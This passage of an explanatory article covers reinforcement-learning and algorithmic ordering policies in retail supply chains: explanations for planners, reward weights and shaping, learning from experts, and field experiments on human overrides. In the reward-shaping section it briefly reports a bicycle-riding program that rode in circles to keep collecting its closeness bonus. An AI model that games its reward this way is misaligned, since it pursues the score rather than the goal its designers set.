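The workflow begins by stating what a sensible policy should do, given the reward and what planners know about the factory. One hypothesis was that low stock of a part makes the policy more likely to produce it. Another was that the policy tends to continue with the part it has just made, unless a different part becomes critical. The researchers then calculated attributions and checked whether they matched these hypotheses.

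If the hypothesis and the attributions agree, planners receive the hypothesis in plain language instead of dozens of charts. If they disagree, the team checks the attributions against the factory's records. A match suggests that the hypothesis is missing something, so the team revises it and tests it again, preferably on new data. If the attributions still conflict with what planners know, the team tries another attribution method. If that doesn't help, it asks the developers to look for a fault in the policy.

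One decision shows both aims. The factory had just made part 5, which had a criticality of zero, while part 8 had reached 1.1. The policy switched to part 8 and continued with it as its criticality fell to 0.88 and then 0.72.

Over about 100 decisions, SHAP's results mostly agreed with both hypotheses. A simpler method, which multiplies each input by the slope of the policy's output, supported both hypotheses for only two of the four parts the factory made. In a second week of data, SHAP's results agreed with the hypotheses again, while the simpler method gave contradictory results. Attribution methods can therefore disagree about the same policy, and a company that uses only one wouldn't notice the disagreement.

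The test was too easy to pass, though. Fischer and colleagues developed their hypotheses partly from the same decisions they then used to test them. The two hypotheses also often predict opposite results, so one or the other will fit most of what is found. For example, the attributions linked higher long-term demand for part 1 with making part 8, which looks wrong. The researchers explained this by suggesting that part 8 may have been more urgent at the time. They acknowledge that the workflow lacks precise rules for deciding when a result contradicts a hypothesis, and that attributions show correlations but can't establish causes. They also had to rebuild the network in different software, and the copy disagreed with the original in five cases.

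A company can make the test harder by changing the inputs directly. For example, it could predict that the policy will choose part 8 in at least 99 of 100 test states where part 8 will run out in 30 minutes and every other part will last a day. For an ordering policy, it could test whether orders respond to extra stock within the proven limits. These predictions don't need an attribution method and leave little room for reinterpretation.

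Strict tests also matter because, as Fischer and colleagues note, people prefer explanations that fit their existing views. A workflow that gives planners explanations they already find plausible might persuade them to accept a policy without teaching them anything about it.

### Trust, understanding and better decisions

Explanations can affect whether planners trust a policy, understand it, and make better decisions. Planners who trust a policy accept its orders. Those who understand it can predict how an order would change if, say, stock were higher. Those who make better decisions accept good orders and change bad ones. These effects don't necessarily occur together, as an invented example shows. Suppose planners review 100 orders, of which 10 are bad. Accepting a bad order costs 200, and changing a good one costs 5.

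| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good orders accepted (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Bad orders accepted (of 10) | 5 | 9 |
| Cost of mistakes | 1,050 | 1,810 |

The explanations raised the share of orders that planners accepted from 85% to 97%, but the planners caught only one bad order instead of five, and their mistakes cost 72% more. A company might report the higher acceptance rate as increased trust.

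None of the studies of RL policies described so far measured any of these outcomes. Siems and colleagues measured the policy's reward, Genetti and colleagues measured revenue and schedule length, and Fischer and colleagues measured how well attributions matched their own hypotheses. All three papers are motivated partly by communication with managers or managers' acceptance of the policy. Fischer and colleagues say that the effects on trust and satisfaction still need to be studied with people, and cite a review that found that research on explaining RL rarely assesses how understandable the explanations are. User studies with supply chain planners therefore seem to have been rare, at least up to 2024.

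### A virtual kitchen

The best evidence on decisions comes from a computer game. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) tested whether short rules taken from a learned policy help people manage a kitchen. Players assign tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to complete four burger orders as quickly as possible. Each order requires chopping the meat, then cooking the burger, then plating it. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, and the opposite is true of the server. Players discover these speeds only by assigning tasks.

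This is a small production-scheduling problem, and its difficulty is typical of sequential decisions. If the server is free and cooking is the only available task, the player can have the server cook, which occupies the server for a long time, or leave the server idle until there is a burger to plate. The best strategy takes 20 steps with all three workers and 34 without the chef.

The researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They used Q-learning to find the value Q(s, a) of every action in every situation, and then looked for the rule that would have helped these players the most. Each candidate has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A program goes through the recorded games, replaces the player's action with the rule's action wherever the condition holds, and adds up the Q values:

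score = average over games of Σ Q(sₜ, aₜ′),

where aₜ′ is the action after any replacement. The rule with the highest score becomes the tip.

Because Q includes later rewards, this method finds the mistakes that do the most harm in the long run, which may not be the most frequent ones. Suppose that in 100 games, players make one mistake 40 times, losing 0.2 steps each time, and another 10 times, losing 3 steps each time. Correcting the frequent mistake saves 8 steps, and correcting the rare one saves 30. The score assumes that following the tip won't greatly change the situations players face later, and Bastani and colleagues report that in practice it didn't.

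The main experiment was randomised and preregistered, with participants from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned a bonus for speed. In one version, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full kitchen. In the other, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full kitchen and then four without the chef. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each version to one of four groups:

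| Group | Advice |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Learned tip | The rule with the highest score |
| Human tip | The advice that earlier players most often suggested |
| Simple statistics | A rule for the situation where players most often differed from the best strategy |

In the version with the disruption, everyone saw the same tip, "chef should never plate", for the first two rounds. The groups received different advice only after the chef had left.

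People who saw the learned tip did substantially better than those in the other groups. They also improved in ways the tip didn't mention, which suggests they worked out why it was good advice and adjusted the rest of their strategy. The other kinds of advice didn't always have this effect. Compliance varied, and participants didn't follow the tip blindly. Bastani and colleagues point out that following good advice could even make results worse if a person then handled the next steps badly, so compliance alone is a poor measure of success.

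The main outcomes were the number of steps in the final round and the share of people who found the best strategy, so the experiment measured understanding only indirectly, through people's decisions. Compliance is some evidence of trust, but people can follow advice they don't trust, especially if they have no better information.

This is good evidence that a learned policy can teach people something useful. It's weaker evidence about supervision, because the people made all the decisions and the policy only supplied advice. The tips were also derived from the best strategy, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would reject bad advice, and rejecting bad advice is the main job of a planner who approves orders. The participants weren't professional planners, and the game had no random demand. Bastani and colleagues expect the findings to apply to more complex work. That is plausible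 for scheduling but less certain for inventory, where good decisions often turn out badly by chance and people find it harder to learn from results.

The format of the advice may also matter, because planners can apply a short rule to many orders without reading a separate attribution for each one. A company could compare its planners' past overrides with a well-tested policy, look for the one habit that costs the most, and teach planners to avoid it. That would take much less of their time than reading explanations for thousands of orders.

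### Testing explanations with planners

A company can test whether explanations help its own planners with a fairly small experiment. It can take a set of past orders and introduce realistic errors into some of them, for example by including demand from a cancelled promotion or counting a delivery twice. All the planners then review the same orders, but only half of the planners, chosen at random, see explanations. The company should measure how many bad orders each group catches, how many good ones it changes and how long the review takes.

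The company could also ask the planners to predict a few of the policy's orders after a change in stock or demand, which tests whether they understand the policy separately from whether they accept its orders. A third group could see the expected costs of the proposed order and one alternative, as in the comparison of 12 and 20 units. If that group catches more of the bad orders than the group with attributions, the company should show planners the consequences of an order instead of the inputs behind it.

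## How do domain experts shape the reward?

Any comparison of two orders depends on what a lost sale and a leftover unit cost, and people set those prices before training starts. The textbook reward has only two, the costs b and h from the first section:

reward = −b × (units short) − h × (units left over).

When a company orders for a single period, a short argument gives the best stock level. Suppose a shop has S units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves b if demand exceeds S and costs h if it doesn't. Adding units pays until the two effects balance, which happens when

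P(demand ≤ S) = b / (b + h).

The base-stock target in the first section came from the same formula. Only the ratio of the costs matters, since doubling both leaves the answer unchanged. The table shows the result for two ratios when demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| b/h | Chance that stock covers demand | Best stock level | Average lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
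| 4 | 80% | 117 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 126 | 0.9 |

These ratios span the range that *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* describes as typical. If the true ratio is 9, a shop that stocks 117 units has combined costs only about 12% higher than one that stocks 126, but it loses more than twice as many sales. An error in the ratio can therefore look small in the reward and still be obvious to customers.

### Why companies struggle to state b and h

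Suppose a product costs 10 and sells for 14. When a shop loses a sale, it loses the margin of 4. The total loss is larger if the customer never comes back and smaller if the customer buys a similar product from the same shop, but ordinary sales records don't show which happened.

The cost of a leftover unit, h, depends on what happens to the unit. If the shop can keep it, and storage and capital cost 30% of the purchase price per year, h is less than 0.01 per day and b is nearly 500 times h. If the product is a sandwich that the shop throws away at closing time, h is 10, and the best stock level covers demand on only 29% of days.

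Alibaba treats one percentage point of stockouts as worth about two days of turnover. This avoids stating the cost of a lost sale (b) or of holding one unit for a day (h), but it still implies a ratio between them. For a product that sells 10 units a day, two more days of turnover mean 20 more units in stock on average. One percentage point fewer stockouts means one fewer stockout day in every 100. If a stockout day loses half the day's demand, that saves 5 sales per 100 days, or 0.05 a day. Treating the two as equal means 0.05 × b = 20 × h, so b is 400 times h.

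For the product that costs 10, this prices a lost sale at about 3.30, slightly less than the margin. If a bad day loses only a tenth of demand, the same weight prices it at about 16. A planner can judge whether those prices are reasonable much more easily than whether a point is worth two days.

The weight can also determine which policy looks best. In Alibaba's offline test, one of the policies trained with Amazon's method had more stockouts but held less stock than the policy Alibaba chose. The last two columns combine the measures into days, and lower is better.

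| Policy | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | At two days per point | At one day per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon's method with the base-stock form | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.55 | −0.63 |

The policy Alibaba chose scores better than the other at a weight of two days per point, but worse at one. The two score equally at 2.81 / 2.18, or about 1.3 days per point. Xie and colleagues trained both policies for the two-day weight, so retraining them for a different weight would change these figures somewhat. Even so, a company's judgment that one policy is better than another depends partly on the weight it chose.

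### Who may change the weights

Alibaba's current system automatically converts the business objectives that staff set, such as service levels and inventory turnover, into reward weights, so the algorithm team doesn't have to translate them by hand. As a result, someone who adjusts what looks like an ordinary business setting can change how the policy orders inventory.

The people most likely to want a change to the reward have a stake in it. A sales manager with an availability target benefits from a higher weight on stockouts, and a finance manager who has to free up cash benefits from a lower one. Either can push the weight too far in good faith, because each sees only one of its effects.

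How soon a change takes effect depends on the design. A reward weight affects decisions through training, so a change at Alibaba would presumably take effect at the next retraining, up to six weeks later. The JD.com policy that Zhao and colleagues describe takes the turnover that staff expect for the coming month as an input, so a new target could affect the next order. A delay leaves more time to catch a mistake, but people may have forgotten what they changed by the time stock levels move.

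It makes sense to treat a new weight as seriously as a new policy. One named person should own the weights and record each change with the reason for it. Before a change takes effect, that person should run a replay under the old and new weights, and sales and finance should both see the results in stockouts and in money tied up in stock.

### Costs the reward leaves out

Good weights can't make up for a cost that the reward omits. This omission is a form of reward misspecification, in which a policy scores well on its reward while the company does badly on something it cares about. A related problem led to the outsourcing rule in the previous section.

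*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) gives good evidence of missing costs, although the supermarket chain it studied used a conventional automated ordering system, not an RL policy. Store managers could change the orders the system recommended. Across 19,417 combinations of item and store in five stores, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter days. The size of the shift depended on factors such as shelf space, demand uncertainty and case size relative to average demand. The researchers infer that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves better stocked, both of which the system ignored.

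Omitting handling costs from the reward would mislead an RL policy, as an invented example shows. The system schedules 100 units for Saturday, and the manager moves them to Thursday. At a holding cost of 0.05 per unit per day, the two extra days cost 10. Shelving a unit costs 0.20 on a quiet Thursday and 0.50 on a Saturday, when it requires overtime, so the move saves 30 in handling and 20 overall. A reward with only b and h would count the manager's decision as a loss of 10. A policy trained on that reward would schedule the next week's delivery for Saturday, and the manager would have to move it again.

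The company could fix this by adding a term to the reward:

−c × max(0, units delivered today − units staff can shelve in normal hours),

where c is the extra cost per unit. The difficulty is that the limit applies to all the store's products together. A policy that orders each product separately would need a price for busy days among its inputs, similar to the storage price in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

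The managers may instead have moved orders to help their own stores at the chain's expense, since a store manager's team does the shelving while head office may bear the cost of the stock. Van Donselaar and colleagues recognise that incentives can lead managers to deviate from a system's advice. Their statistical results favour the explanation that managers were responding to costs missing from the system, but the study covers only five stores of one chain, and the researchers inferred the managers' reasons from their orders. Before adding a cost to the reward, a company should measure it directly, in this case from shelving times and overtime records.

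The reward is the right place for costs that recur and that the company is willing to trade off against others. Experts' other knowledge should be handled differently. If marketing has cancelled a promotion, that fact belongs in the policy's state. If the warehouse can't physically hold more than 80 pallets, a hard limit on orders is safer than a penalty. A one-off event such as a broken-down lorry calls for an override.

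### Shaping the reward with a known rule

Experts also know ordering rules that work reasonably well, and training can use them. In reward shaping, designers add an extra reward F for behaviour they expect to be good. This extra reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to ride a bicycle to a destination and gave it a bonus for moving closer. It learned to ride in circles because it could collect the bonus repeatedly without arriving.

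Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how desirable the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, but moving back costs about as much, so going round in circles gains nothing.

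The proof that this preserves the best policy is short. Starting from state s₀, the discounted total of all the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The final term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total and doesn't change which policy is best.

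*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient, so no other kind of bonus can offer this guarantee for every problem. It also warns that careless shaping can slow learning or stop it from finding the best policy.

De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022), in *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on simulated perishable goods. An existing ordering rule served as a teacher for an RL policy. Their potential depends on the order as well as the state:

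Φ(s, a) = −k × |a†(s) − a|.

Here a is the policy's order, a†(s) is what the teacher would order, and k is 50. They also used a variant of the bonus that looks back one step:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ.

Suppose the teacher would order 6 units and the policy orders 8. The policy's reward falls by 100 now and rises by about 101 in the next period, which is worth 100 after discounting at γ = 0.99. The penalty steers the policy early in training, before it has learned to take later rewards into account, and mostly cancels out afterwards.

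De Moor and colleagues tested two teachers in eight settings, with products that last two periods. One teacher was the base-stock rule, which doesn't account for the stock's age. The other was the best rule known for perishable goods, which has two target levels and orders extra to replace units expected to expire. With the better teacher, the shaped policies clearly beat the unshaped ones, and in four of the eight settings they also beat the teacher. With the base-stock teacher, training was faster and steadier, but the final policies were no better than the unshaped ones, most of which already outperformed that rule.

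For products that last three to five periods, shaping helped with either teacher, but the policies seldom beat the better rule, so a company that already uses that rule would gain little from RL. The researchers compared the best of 50 trained networks for each method, which might understate how much the added stability would help a company that can do only a few training runs.

The expert's rule has blind spots, such as ignoring the age of stock, and these also shape the reward. In theory, their influence should disappear by the end of training. However, the proof doesn't cover neural networks, which only approximate long-run values, or the look-back variant while the policy is still changing. Some trained policies outperformed the rule that guided them, which is the evidence that such rules don't hold policies back. But deviating from the rule by one unit temporarily adds a penalty of 50,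 ten times the cost of a lost sale in these tests, so a policy might stay close to a bad rule if training ends early. Amazon's structural penalty, by contrast, never cancels out, so it can permanently change which policy is best if the property it enforces is wrong for the business.

### Imitating reference decisions

The JD.com policy learned from reference decisions instead of a rule, first by imitation and then by RL. The optimisation program that produced those decisions sets how many days of demand each product category's order should cover. It tests every possible number of days against past demand, then picks the combination that holds the least stock while keeping lost sales below a cap.

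Managers' preferences enter through the cap, without anyone asking managers about it. The researchers try different caps until the simulated turnover matches the company's past turnover. Managers don't have to state any weights, but the method assumes that past turnover was what the company wanted. If buyers had overstocked for years, the reference decisions would keep roughly the same total excess but spread it more sensibly across categories.

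The RL stage can't easily correct this. Half of its reward measures how close an order is to the reference decision. The other half is +1 if the order does better than the reference on both turnover and lost sales in simulation, −1 if it does worse on both, and 0 otherwise. An order that prevents many lost sales but requires slightly more stock scores 0 on this second half. Training therefore rewards improvements only when they keep the old balance between stock and availability.

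In an offline test on 5,319 snack products, the finished policy's total cost was 9.7% lower than that of JD.com's existing system. A base-stock rule with a suitable demand distribution was already 7% cheaper than the existing system, so the formula from the start of this section accounts for most of the saving.

The reference decisions were too cautious for a major promotion because most of the data comes from ordinary weeks. The team therefore trained the policy further on a small set of experts' orders. The table compares three versions with the existing system, using data from that promotion.

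| Version | Turnover time (days) | In-stock rate (points) | Holding cost | Stockout cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.8 | +1.0 | −2.9% | −14.7% | −10.0% |
| Imitation, then RL | −1.0 | +0.96 | −3.7% | −14.0% | −9.9% |
| Imitation, then RL with experts' orders | −0.6 | +1.2 | −1.5% | −17.6% | −11.2% |

The experts' orders helped by little more than one percentage point of total cost. Without them, RL added nothing to imitation in this test. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to an unwritten instruction to keep goods available during promotions, which the experts' orders reflected and the optimisation program didn't contain. Relying on experts in this way can also easily introduce bias. Managers notice empty shelves during a promotion right away, but they may not connect unsold stock a month later with the person who ordered it, so experts have good reason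 to order too much. Any test of their orders should continue well past the end of the promotion.

The field trial from the second section looks weaker on closer reading. Its main results compare the trial products with similar products over the same month, but some of the difference between the two groups already existed a year earlier, when both used the old system. Subtracting that earlier difference reduces the improvement in turnover time from 5.27 days to 4.07, and the improvement in the in-stock rate from 2.29% to 0.47%.

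JD.com's managers also chose the trial products, favoring those where people rarely changed the system's orders. This makes the comparison between the two algorithms cleaner, but it leaves out many of the products for which planners thought they had information the system lacked. Learning from experts might matter most for those products.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Another approach is to infer which costs would justify the experts' choices. In the example with average demand of 100, a planner who stocks 117 units is acting as if b/h were 4, and one who stocks 126 is acting as if it were 9.

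In *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023) studied the Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a government-owned alcohol retailer where store managers, not an RL policy, decide what to order. They used two years of daily data to estimate a separate model for each of 634 managers, and found that the implied cost of holding stock differed greatly between managers.

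Some of these differences are probably real, since a cramped city shop has less room than a suburban one. Others might come from the managers' beliefs about demand. Suppose a manager agrees that a lost sale costs nine times as much as a leftover unit, but thinks demand has a standard deviation of 13 instead of 20. This manager would also stock 117 units. The order alone can't show whether a manager sees the costs differently or misjudges demand. If the manager has misjudged demand, a policy trained on the inferred costs would have that mistake built into its objective.

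Van Donselaar and colleagues used past choices more directly. Their method learns how store managers changed the system's recommendations and adjusts new ones in the same way. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average days of stock. The method is based on management coefficients theory, which holds that a formula can keep the sensible pattern in a person's decisions and drop the day-to-day inconsistency. However, the formula also keeps any consistent bias.

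Preference learning asks experts to choose between results. For example, a planner might see one policy with a stockout rate of 3% and a turnover time of 20 days, and another with 2% and 23 days. Choosing the second implies that a percentage point is worth at least three days. More pairs narrow the weight down further. People don't answer consistently, so the usual model treats each choice as partly random:

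P(choose B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two results. A program then searches for the weights that make the planners' actual answers most likely.

Developers of language models use this method widely. Zhao and colleagues drew on it but replaced the pairwise choices with reference decisions. Few tests with supply chain planners seem to have been published, so the case for it here rests mostly on how simple the questions are. Recent events could easily distort the answers. A planner who spent last week apologising for empty shelves, for example, will probably prefer the policy with fewer stockouts. Repeating the questions a month later, and also asking people in finance, would give some idea of how far to trust the result.

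### Questioning managers through a language model

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* describes a system for small businesses that have no analysts. A language model interviews the manager and fills in a table of 12 items, including the holding cost, the penalty for unmet demand, the lead time and the manager's tolerance for risk. It asks about anything missing and points out contradictions. In one test conversation about a bike repair shop, the simulated manager first said that unmet demand was lost and later that some customers would wait, and the model asked which was correct. Separate software then computes an (s,S) rule and an RL policy and recommends the one that better fits the manager's preferences.

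In 70 simulated cases, the resulting policies cost 32.1% less on average than those proposed by GPT-4o, now an old model, after its own conversation with the manager. But GPT-4o did no better when the researchers gave it all the correct figures directly. The advantage therefore came mainly from the software that computes the policy, and the result is little evidence of whether the interview drew out the right costs. The manager in these tests was another language model, trained on the answers of 66 people playing the role of a store manager. Real managers might be less cooperative, or more confident about figures they have never checked.

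Checking for contradictions can't catch a mistake that a manager makes consistently. One completed table in the paper lists a holding cost of $5 per unit per day and a penalty of $15 per unit. With those values, the best stock level under the single-period formula would cover demand 75% of the time. If the manager had meant $5 per week, the right figure would be about 95%, but nothing in the conversation would look contradictory.

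The question about risk is even more sensitive. The manager gives a number λ from −10 to 10, and the software picks the policy with the lowest value of

average cost + e^(−λ) × standard deviation of cost.

The weight on variability is 0.05 at λ = 3 and 20 at λ = −3, a 400-fold difference that few managers would guess from such a scale. The 70 tests assumed a manager who didn't mind risk, so they provide no evidence on how well this question works.

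The system could guard against both problems by showing the manager what their answers would lead to before it recommends a policy. For example, it could show that a policy based on these costs would leave the shelf empty about one day in four. A manager who can't put a price on a lost sale can probably still judge whether that is acceptable.

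## Do human overrides improve automated decisions?

Even a policy with a well-chosen reward sometimes places an order that looks wrong to a planner. The planner may be right, because people learn things that never reach the system, such as a supplier's plan to close a factory for repairs. People also catch plain errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million without human supervision, and other failures that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000.

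But planners also bring bias, meaning a consistent error in one direction, and noise, meaning changes that vary for no good reason. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give a formula for when a planner's information outweighs the noise. Write ε for the error in the system's forecast and η for the planner's change to it. The variance of the final error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

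σ_ε² + σ_η² + 2 · cov(ε, η).

The last term is negative when the planner tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. The planner reduces the scatter only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ σ_η².

Suppose the system's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, the planner's changes have one of 10, and the correlation between them is −0.2. The error variance rises from 400 to 400 + 100 − 80 = 420, so the planner makes the forecast worse even though the changes tend to offset the system's errors. If the planner made every change half as large, the error variance would be 400 + 25 − 40 = 385, and the forecast would improve.

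### Alibaba's trial of final orders

The only direct evidence on this question for RL comes from Alibaba. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the traditional way of replenishing stock, in which human buyers could ignore an algorithm's recommendations, with a new one, in which an RL policy placed the orders and nobody could override it. The main trial ran on Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. An earlier test began in April 2020 at a Shanghai site of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain.

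The first version of the policy used signals such as page views and social media trends. A later version also estimated how the supplier would respond to each order. It drew on fictitious play, a game theory method in which each player chooses the best response to the others' past behavior. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives the example of a lockdown in which doubling an order lengthens the lead time by 30% and lowers the fill rate (the share of the order that the supplier delivers) by 20%.

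Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that an order for 100 units normally arrives after 10 days with 90 units, while an order for 200 arrives after 13 days with 144. If the product sells 10 units a day and the shelf is empty by day 10, the larger order brings 54 more units, but the store loses 30 sales during the three extra days. A buyer who reacts to the empty shelf by doubling the next order makes the delay longer.

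Alibaba's buyers seem to have done this during the lockdowns. Their products had larger orders but more stockouts, whereas larger orders normally mean fewer stockouts. Over the whole trial, Liu and colleagues report that the policy reduced both stockouts and inventory compared with the buyers. They estimate that for goods with $10 million in daily sales, the first version of the policy would add $19 million a year to profit (about 0.5% of sales) and the later version $31 million (about 0.85%).

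This is evidence for letting an RL policy make the final decision, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overrides. The new arrangement removed the buyers' discretion and probably also brought in a better algorithm, so some of the gain might have remained if buyers could still override the algorithm. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, and the pandemic made the study period unusual.

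The policy also did best on slow-moving products, for which buyers had little time. Some buyers had been managing thousands of products each, and the policy reduced that number by 70%. Buyers kept talking to suppliers, who sometimes share inside information. They also kept managing the bestsellers and the products with frequent promotions, which required coordination with marketing. The trial therefore provides little evidence about overrides on bestsellers, although Alibaba has since given those to a later RL policy too.

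### Two experiments with spare parts

The best-known experiment on overrides took place at an American car parts retailer. The retailer used a forecasting tool, not an RL policy, to flag products that were selling too poorly to justify their shelf space. Its buyers, called merchants, rejected more than half of the flags and kept the products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the merchants were right. For 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

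The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but the effect depended on the product's age. For products still new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which include most car parts.

The likely reason is that new products have little sales history, but merchants can ask suppliers about them. Car dealers repair cars under warranty and buy the parts directly from manufacturers, so manufacturers know which new parts are failing long before independent retailers sell any. In interviews, merchants said they often discussed this with suppliers.

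A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, probably the same one, had the opposite result on average. Merchants could change the demand forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to decide what to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that, across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, this raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the merchants out. In terms of the formula above, the merchants' noise added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error, and their information removed 4,130.

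The benefit was uneven. The table shows the average squared forecast error, where lower is better. High earners are the half of products with the most gross profit in the previous year.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New to the market | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High earners | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low earners | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for low earners could be due to chance, but profit shows a similar pattern. The top fifth of products by gross profit accounted for 97% of the total gain, and in part of the bottom half the changes reduced profit. The researchers calculated that restricting the merchants to the top 30% of products would have produced slightly more profit than letting them change everything, with far less work.

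Neither experiment directly compared correcting a system's inputs with overriding its decisions. The two experiments also involved different decisions, since the first covered only products that the tool had selected for removal. It may still be better for people to correct the inputs and leave the decisions alone, because merchants know things about demand but have no special skill at turning a forecast into a stocking decision for hundreds of stores.

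### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested whether it can tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. Its pricing system forecasts each product's weekly demand at 15 discount levels, then chooses the discounts with an optimisation program rather than an RL policy. Category managers can increase a discount but not reduce it, and their discount applies in every country, while the system sets a separate price for each. They intervened in about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for 15% of revenue.

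Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two randomised experiments. They ranked the managers' proposals by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the system's price. For example, if the system proposed a 20% discount with a predicted profit of €1,000, a manager's proposal of 50% with a predicted profit of €600 would rank much lower than one of 25% with a predicted profit of €980.

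The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only proposals that ranked poorly. Blocking them significantly increased profit, and the worst-ranked proposals did the most damage. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked proposals of every quality. Blocking them reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Well-ranked proposals had raised profit, so blocking them cancelled out any gain from blocking the poorly ranked ones.

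A weakness of the ranking is that it relies on the same forecasts the managers are trying to correct. If a manager spots a fashion trend that the forecast misses, the price they propose will look unprofitable, and a strict filter would block it. The experiments suggest that such cases were a minority of the worst-ranked proposals, but a company using such a filter should let a few low-ranked proposals through at random to check.

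### Changes to forecasts and shop orders

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million daily machine-learning forecasts for products in individual stores of a large European grocery retailer in 2019. The study doesn't involve RL. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts, or about 1.5 million, and only half of the changes improved the forecast. When planners knew something the system couldn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improvement rose to more than 70%.

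Large increases were common but often wrong, while large decreases were rarer and more accurate. Double counting is one cause of the mistaken increases. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units, a discount will add 50, and the system forecasts 150. A planner who doesn't realise that the forecast includes the discount may raise it to 200. Optimism seems to be another cause. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found a similar pattern. Changes helped for just over half of products, increases were more likely to do harm, and decreases usually helped, especially large ones.

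These two studies compare forecasts with sales without running an experiment, which may make decreases look better than they are. If a planner lowers a forecast, the store orders less and may sell out. Recorded sales are then low, so the lower forecast looks accurate. Raising a forecast can also be a good decision even when it makes the forecast less accurate. When a lost sale costs much more than a leftover unit, a planner who distrusts the stock calculation may raise the forecast simply to get more stock.

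Shop managers' orders are closer to the decisions an RL policy would make. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some stores and left others unchanged. The system used a moving average of past sales, one of the simplest forecasting methods. Service levels rose by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time each day on ordering.

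Managers could override the system's recommendations. For popular items, they often ordered earlier or in larger quantities than recommended, and said in interviews that they expected demand to rise before the moving average could reflect it. For slow sellers, they tended to delay orders because they worried about unsold stock. Li and colleagues argue that this discretion compensates for the algorithm's simplicity. They may be right, but they compared these stores with stores that had no system, so the comparison can't show whether the system would have done better or worse without overrides.

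Another field experiment on store ordering, described in the talk abstract *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, gives reason to doubt that overrides improve decisions. It found a "compliance trap" in which managers' departures from the recommendations were worst when the algorithm was most accurate. Managers were more inclined to follow the algorithm when demand was hard to forecast, which is when their own judgement would have been most valuable. The suggested explanation is that people trust themselves with easy decisions and defer to the algorithm on hard ones.

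### Predicting deviations in a warehouse

In Alibaba's warehouses, a conventional optimisation algorithm tells workers which box to use for each package and how to fill it. Workers deviate from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl, a co-author of the grocery study, notes in her slides on this research that about three-quarters of the switches are to a larger box and that packing then takes about 50% longer.

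Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from the box an algorithm prescribes. Sometimes the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. At other times, the items would fit in the prescribed box, but only in an arrangement that the worker can't find or doesn't want to attempt. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance.

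In a randomised experiment, this reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% among the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The gain is modest, but the approach is useful because it uses repeated overrides as information about the system. The supermarket managers' habit of moving deliveries to quieter days was informative in the same way.

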